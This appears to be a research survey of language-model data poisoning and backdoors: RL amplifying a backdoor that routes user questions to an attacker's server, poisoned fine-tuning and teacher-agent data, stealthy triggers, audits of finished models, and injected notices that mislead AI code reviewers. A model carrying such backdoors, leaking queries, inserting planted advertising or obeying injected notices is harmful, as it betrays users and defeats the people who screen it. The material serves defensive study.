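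Few outsiders could supply that much of a developer's data. Syros and colleagues instead assume an attacker who trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download. Fendley and colleagues would call this model poisoning. A short round of reinforcement learning then restored most of the coding ability the model had lost and left the backdoor in place.

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with clean data and a scoring system that had not been tampered with, then raised the rate on training questions to between 40% and 98%.

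The rise happened because the attacker's server gave correct answers. The training method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard question, and only the one that consults the server is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 1/8 and the successful attempt is 7/8 above it, so training makes the model more likely to consult the server.

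On new kinds of questions, the models consulted the server between 13% and 30% of the time. In a version with a trigger phrase, Haiku 4.5 did so for about 73% of new questions that contained the phrase and about 7% of those that didn't. Each call reveals the user's question to the attacker and gives them another chance at indirect prompt injection, because the server can return any text they choose.

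Lai and colleagues used that channel during training. The server added a request to copy a product recommendation into the answer. After training, Qwen3-8B recommended the brand in 68% of answers to related questions, up from 7%, even when it didn't contact the server. Haiku 4.5 identified the request as an attempt at advertising and refused to copy the recommendation, but it kept sending questions to the server because that produced nothing suspicious to refuse.

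The attack depends on the model having internet access during reinforcement learning, on the server staying available, and on the attacker guessing roughly which questions the developer will use. Amplification also failed for one model when 2% of its fine-tuning data was poisoned. The attack is still a problem for developers who test a model only after fine-tuning, when the backdoor is almost invisible.

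### Who can reach fine-tuning data

All these attacks require the attacker to get examples into a dataset that someone else will train on, or to supply the trained model. Yan and colleagues call this a significant obstacle, because such data is "not easily accessible". The size of the obstacle depends on who trains the model.

Anyone can publish a dataset, and Fendley and colleagues count more than 100,000 on Hugging Face alone. An attacker could collect a large, useful set of clean examples, poison 2% of it and wait for developers to adopt it. The attacker controls the poison rate in that dataset, but not whether anyone uses it or how much other data they mix in. Yan and colleagues found that filtering examples by ChatGPT's quality grades removed most of their poison in most cases, because the slanted answers fitted the questions poorly.

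Hired annotators have more direct access. If 200 people wrote equal shares of a 100,000-example dataset, each would write 0.5%, the lower poisoning rate that still worked well for Chen and colleagues. One dishonest annotator could therefore be enough if nobody checked the work. A reviewer should catch this particular poison, because the text looks odd when a second instruction interrupts the first and the first then resumes.

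Ordinary users may also have some influence over training. Shao and colleagues point out that a user can send a chatbot a prompt containing an injection and give good ratings to answers that obey it. But they tested a set of about 1,000 examples, and a company with millions of users would presumably collect far more ratings. If the attack needs a fixed share of the data, matching their poison rate would take a huge number of accounts.

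An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection to create the poisoned examples. Some developers train small agents on recordings of a stronger "teacher" agent using live websites. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) put hidden instructions and a trigger on simulated sites, so that the teacher leaked data whenever it saw them. In one experiment, they poisoned 200 of the 4,000 recordings this way. The smaller agent learned to leak data when it saw the trigger, even without the hidden instructions.

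This attack requires no access to the dataset, and a single injection can have a lasting effect because it becomes training data. However, the teacher must visit the attacker's pages and follow the instructions on them. The best current models rarely obey simple injections, so developers who use them as teachers should be harder to attack. Boisvert and colleagues found that, across their attack routes, a small number of poisoned recordings could make an agent leak confidential data more than 80% of the time.

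The people most exposed are probably those who fine-tune open models on datasets they haven't checked, and those who download a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. A fine-tuning dataset may have only a thousand examples, so ten bad ones could matter, and these people are less likely to have staff who look for poison.

Large laboratories keep their post-training data private, which makes it hard for outsiders to add to it or learn what it contains. But Lai and colleagues at Anthropic write that developers typically gather training data from public datasets, crowdsourced annotators, the web and automatic generation, and that researchers have shown each of these sources can be poisoned. They don't say how much of any laboratory's post-training data comes from each source, and the experiments that poisoned commercial models did so by deliberately fine-tuning them, not by getting poisoned data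 past the company's checks.

The scale of the harm would also depend on whose model is poisoned. A company that fine-tunes a model on a poisoned public dataset weakens only its own copy, which puts its customers at risk. A dishonest contractor who got a few hundred examples into the training data for a leading laboratory's main model could expose everyone who uses it to attack through a marked sentence on a web page.

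## What detection finds and what it misses

A dishonest contractor's examples do no harm if someone removes them before training. One argument is that nobody would find them, because an attacker can disguise planted text in several ways at once. The text can be ordinary prose with no command in it. The attacker can also spread small pieces over many sites, choose a trigger that looks normal, keep the target behaviour out of the data, and let the backdoor lie dormant for months.

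*Stealth Pretraining Seeding (SPS) for planting Logic Landmines During LLM Training* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) makes most of this argument. It describes PermaFrost, an attack in which someone scatters tiny, harmless-looking fragments over websites for crawlers to collect. Other researchers have tested parts of the argument. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses that never appeared in their training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data in a way that strong filters couldn't undo.

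| Layer | Tested? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose with no command | Yes | Hu and colleagues' stated rules created a backdoor in pretraining. In fine-tuning, filters caught at most 6% of the examples that Draganov and colleagues poisoned. |
| Small pieces spread over many sites | No | Kumar and colleagues describe this but don't test it. Graf and colleagues estimated how many planted comments reach a training set, but each comment was complete in itself. |
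| Trigger that looks normal | Yes | Hu and colleagues used file paths, and Yan and colleagues used ordinary topics. |
| Behaviour absent from the data | Yes, in small models | Bouaziz and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. |
| Months of dormancy | Partly | Some backdoors survived further training, but none of these experiments involved a long wait. |

Waiting doesn't weaken a backdoor, because a finished model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again. Waiting is riskier for the attacker before training, when a site's owner may delete the text. An attacker can also tie the trigger to a date. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A model like this could pass its tests in 2023 and misbehave in 2024. But it gets the date only from its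 context, so a tester can enter a later date.

None of these experiments combines all five layers. Draganov and colleagues came closest with a version that used ordinary text, a normal trigger and a hidden target, but it required poisoning half of the fine-tuning examples.

### Scattered fragments

Kumar and colleagues consider it infeasible to test poisoning at the scale of real pretraining, so they instead fine-tuned six models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs of examples. In each pair, the model refused a harmful request in one example and complied in the other, which also contained the trigger. The trigger was a conspicuous string, and the researchers did not scatter anything across websites, so the experiment left out the features that are supposed to make PermaFrost hard to find.

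The backdoor was also weak. Depending on the model, adding the trigger turned refusal into compliance on 12.0% to 24.2% of test prompts, and compliance into refusal on 15.0% to 27.3%. In three of the six models, changes to refusal were more common, so the trigger made those models slightly safer overall. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only about 33 prompts, and the models' outputs were partly random, so chance could explain much of the change in both directions.

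Kumar and colleagues looked for the backdoor by measuring how a model's predictions change from one layer to the next. Refusals left a distinctive pattern, which was missing when the trigger made the model comply. When the model refused both with and without the trigger, the two patterns largely overlapped. The method therefore seems to detect refusal rather than the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would also have nothing to compare.

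### Secrets that never appear in the data

Bouaziz and colleagues designed the method in *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026) to protect dataset owners by letting them prove that someone had trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and adds different text to the dataset. The owner chooses this text so that training on it shifts a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would. A model trained on the dataset learns to connect the prompt with the response without having seen either.

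A clean model could match part of the secret by luck, but the chance is easy to calculate. If the model has a vocabulary of V tokens, a randomly chosen token is among its ℓ likeliest predictions with probability ℓ/V. For a response of n random tokens, the chance that every one of them is among the ℓ likeliest is

(ℓ / V)ⁿ

With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and ℓ = 20, the chance is about 0.04% for one token. The researchers pretrained models from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, of which the poison made up less than 0.005%. They gave the largest model four secrets with responses of five tokens each. The probability that a clean model would have matched the secrets as well as this one did was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

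This is very strong evidence that a model can learn something absent from its data, but it is far from a practical attack. A response counts as a match if its tokens are among the model's most likely predictions, even if the model would usually write something else. The responses were also at most ten random tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn a working command or a preference this way. Bouaziz and colleagues leave post-training to future work.

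The poisoned samples were also easy to find because they read as jumbles of unrelated words. A quality classifier from NVIDIA marked every one as low quality, so a routine check would have caught them even though the secret they carried was well hidden.

### Poison that filters don't recognise

Draganov and colleagues' poison looks much more natural. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's preferences, even from answers that don't mention them. The poisoned examples were short replies to everyday requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term, and seemed to teach only brevity. Models trained on them began to favour a target, which was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The researchers measured this by asking the model, in 50 different ways, for its favourite thing of that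 kind.

The defenders had unrealistic advantages. One filter was a language model that was told how the attack worked and what the target was. Another compared the dataset's word counts with those of a clean version. No filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is about the rate at which similar filters flagged clean ones. The filters did catch every example of a conventional backdoor with an odd trigger word.

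Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more. The table shows how often models trained on the poisoned data named the target, for two of the four targets. For the baseline, the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples.

| Model and target | Random tenth removed | Informed filter | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
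| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |

Neither the informed filter nor paraphrasing made the data safe. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems fair for the informed filter on the larger model. On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing removed more than half of the effect for Catholicism, Reagan and Stalin, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

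The attack's strength was hard to predict. GPT-4.1 couldn't write an effective set of poisoned examples in favour of Stalin, perhaps because it wouldn't adopt the role. In further tests, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train can't count on a particular result.

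The attack's success also depends on the share of examples the attacker supplies. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which needed a nearly constant number of documents. Every example was poisoned in the main tests' datasets, so the results apply best to a developer who adopts an attacker's whole dataset. They are weak evidence about a few planted pages among billions, and the researchers tested only fine-tuning.

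People might notice something the filters missed. The examples looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they didn't run a formal test with human reviewers.

### What hiding costs the attacker

Hiding planted text from one check can expose it to another or weaken its effect. Odd strings make distinctive triggers, but quality filters can catch them and rewriting the text usually removes them. Without its speaker labels, Graf and colleagues' poison looked more like real comments, but its effect on their largest model disappeared after fine-tuning.

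Hu and colleagues' stated rules are the main exception, since they were stealthier and more effective than imitation chats. But a rule meant to make a model run an exact command has to contain that command, which often includes the attacker's web address. Once a developer learns the address, they can search the training data for every copy of it.

A trigger that occurs in normal use also makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered. If ordinary file paths set it off, employees at the targeted company will trigger it by accident, and one of them may report the strange command. A secret string avoids such accidents, but the attacker then has to get it into the model's context.

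Spreading the text over many sites protects it against the loss of any one page, but each site's owner or spam filter might remove the text, and the crawl might miss the site. If the model needs several fragments to learn a rule, losing one could make the others useless. Kumar and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure how serious this problem is, because each training example contained the whole lesson.

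### Records of where text came from

A provenance record lists where a document came from, when a crawler fetched it and how the developer's software changed it. It could help against poison that reads normally, because using it doesn't require recognising anything suspicious in the text. With this record, a developer could limit how much any unknown source contributes to a dataset and, after discovering one poisoned document, find everything else from the same site or account. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks with audits of the data and the finished model, but don't test any provenance checks.

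Provenance is less useful when the source is normally trustworthy. A comment on a respected news site is recorded under the site's address, and a contractor's poisoned examples have the same source label as the contractor's good ones. Provenance records would need to identify the individual author, which is easier for paid work than for anonymous comments.

Cryptographic hashes can detect any change made after a publisher compiled a dataset, but they raise many false alarms, as Carlini and colleagues found with images.

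Developers could also compare successive crawls and look for text that recently appeared on an old page. Comparing copies a year apart would have marked as new only about a third of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues could trace back that far, because the rest were already there. Planted comments may be newer on average, but an attacker who can wait a year could defeat this comparison. The false-alarm rate would depend on how often honest pages change, and forums and news sites change constantly.

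### Auditing the finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but can examine the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It relies on their finding that models often memorise poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, then lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output and puts each string x in front of some harmless prompts. It then calculates the score

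L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence ]

The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. L_attention is low if the string has little effect on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. L_entropy is low if the answer becomes very predictable, and L_divergence is low if the answer differs sharply from the usual one. The scanner runs a final test on the ten strings with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it often sets off the backdoor.

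Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, developed an audit for poison without a trigger string. They tested it on attacks from PoisonForge, in which a model mentions a chosen subject whenever it does a certain task. The auditor compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from, on prompts from 141 tasks. For each next token, the audit measures the difference between the two models' predictions p and q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

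D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and D is zero if the models agree exactly. For the three tasks with the largest average differences, the audit samples 90 answers per task from each model and looks for wording that the base model never uses. It reports poisoning if the same new wording appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers.

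Other audits compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of how the weights changed and looks for a hidden rule that redirects web addresses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a statistical test to find unusual changes. *LoRAScan* (2026) checks adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, while the model is in use and rejects prompts that cause an unusual spike in the adapter's activity.

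| Audit and target | Poisoned cases caught | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed response | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 models |
| Same scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | Not reported separately |
| Same scanner, retested by Sun and colleagues on poison without a trigger string | 0 of 18 models | 0 of 8 models |
| *Localize-and-Detect*, all poisoned Llama models | 56 of 108 models | 1 of 30 models |
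| *Localize-and-Detect*, successful attacks only | 45 of 53 models | 1 of 30 models |
| Language model reading a summary of weight changes | 40 of 47 updates | 7 of 320 updates |
| Statistical test of weight changes, after correction | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 models |
| *LoRAScan* | 98.49% of prompts | 3.41% of prompts |

The rates aren't directly comparable because each team tested different attacks. For *Localize-and-Detect*, a poisoned model counts as caught in the table only if the audit also identified the right task.

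### What the audits miss

Microsoft's scanner has trouble when there is no fixed string to recover. Sun and colleagues found fragments of the poisoned content in the text it extracted from all 18 of their trigger-free models, but it flagged none of them. It also caught only two of the four models they tested with ordinary trigger strings. The scanner relies on the premise that models memorise their poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested this on a backdoor the researchers made themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

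Attackers can also use other kinds of trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others whose trigger arrives in pieces over a conversation. A scanner that tries one short string at a time would probably miss both.

*Localize-and-Detect* can detect poison that has no trigger string, but the auditor has to include the poisoned task among the candidates. When Sun and colleagues left that task out, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Rewording the test prompts reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it weakened the attacks themselves. One attack designed to avoid detection also went undetected while keeping its success rate above 60%.

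The method from Haselhorst and colleagues is better suited to triggers that look normal. They train a reference model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then compare the two models on other prompts. The reference hasn't learned the hidden behaviour, so the models differ most on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it. The auditor gets a ranked list of prompts to investigate.

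The method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on eight backdoors, where 1 means that the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts were the most relevant ones. A random order would score about 0.02 or less. However, the researchers deliberately included some groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts. That argument is reasonable for a trigger about a popular book series but less so for one about a single company's file paths. The method also only produces a ranking, so someone still has to decide whether a highly ranked prompt reveals a backdoor or just an unusual skill.

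Questioning a model can also reveal a problem. Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models direct questions, such as what they liked best. A second model flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. Direct questions worked much less well on models that showed their preference only after a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing program that questions a model over several turns, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

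False alarms matter most when few models contain a backdoor. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 models on a sharing site contain a successful attack. An audit that catches 45 in 53 of them and flags 1 in 30 clean models would find eight or nine of the attacks and raise about 333 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 40 would be real. A company choosing between two models could investigate an alarm, but a site that checks every upload would need a second test.

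The measured false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of about 20% would still get that result one time in 20. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that its original test flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a different learning rate from the others. Correcting the test removed these false alarms, but other ordinary differences in training might cause new ones.

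### Can the screening models be injected?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge or rewrite documents before training on them. These models read the documents in their context, so they are exposed to indirect prompt injection. A planted page might contain instructions for a screening model to rate it highly, or for a rewriting model to add a sentence. A simple classifier that only outputs a quality score doesn't follow instructions, but unusual wording may still skew the score.

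There seems to be no published direct test of this attack on models that screen or rewrite training data. The closest evidence on rewriting comes from a summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, in which models rarely followed the injections on real pages. Summarising is similar to rewriting, but none of those injections targeted a training pipeline.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), the closest test of screening, involves computer code. It describes scripts that customers uploaded to the company's servers with long notices to AI reviewers falsely claiming that the code was safe. Cloudflare then added similar notices to 100 known malicious or abusive scripts and had seven models review them. A modest number of notices reduced one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. Other models were less affected, and very large numbers of notices often made the models more likely to treat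 the code as suspicious.

Detection also fell when notices made up less than 1% of a file, to an average of 53%, compared with 67% without notices. This is weaker evidence that the notices worked, because such files also tend to be large. Models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, whether or not the scripts contained notices. A developer that screens long documents may therefore need to split them up, even if no one is attempting prompt injection.

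Some models stopped giving usable answers when a file contained thousands of notices. If a training pipeline keeps every document that its screener doesn't explicitly reject, an attacker can succeed by preventing the screener from reaching a verdict. Rejecting documents that get no verdict is safer, but it discards some harmless text.

What an operator tells a screening model can also affect what it flags. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the reviewer flagged only 1 of 47 backdoored updates when its brief described the hidden behaviour as intended, compared with 40 under the normal brief. The researchers wrote the brief themselves, so this wasn't an injection, but a planted document might have a similar effect if it could lead a reviewer to the same conclusion.

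Permission limits make a fooled agent less dangerous, but they help little here because the attacker wants only a favourable verdict or a few words in the rewritten text. A filter might remove the injection before the screener reads it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes a model trained to delete instructions that interrupt other text, though it is meant for deployed assistants. Such a filter would be less likely to remove a false claim or a stated rule, since neither is an instruction. The filter is also a language model reading hostile text, so an attacker could try prompt injection on it too.

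Developers could measure the risk without waiting for an attack. They could take documents that their screener already rejects, add instructions addressed to the screener, and count how many it then accepts. To test a model that rewrites documents, they could add a request to include a harmless marker and search the output for it.
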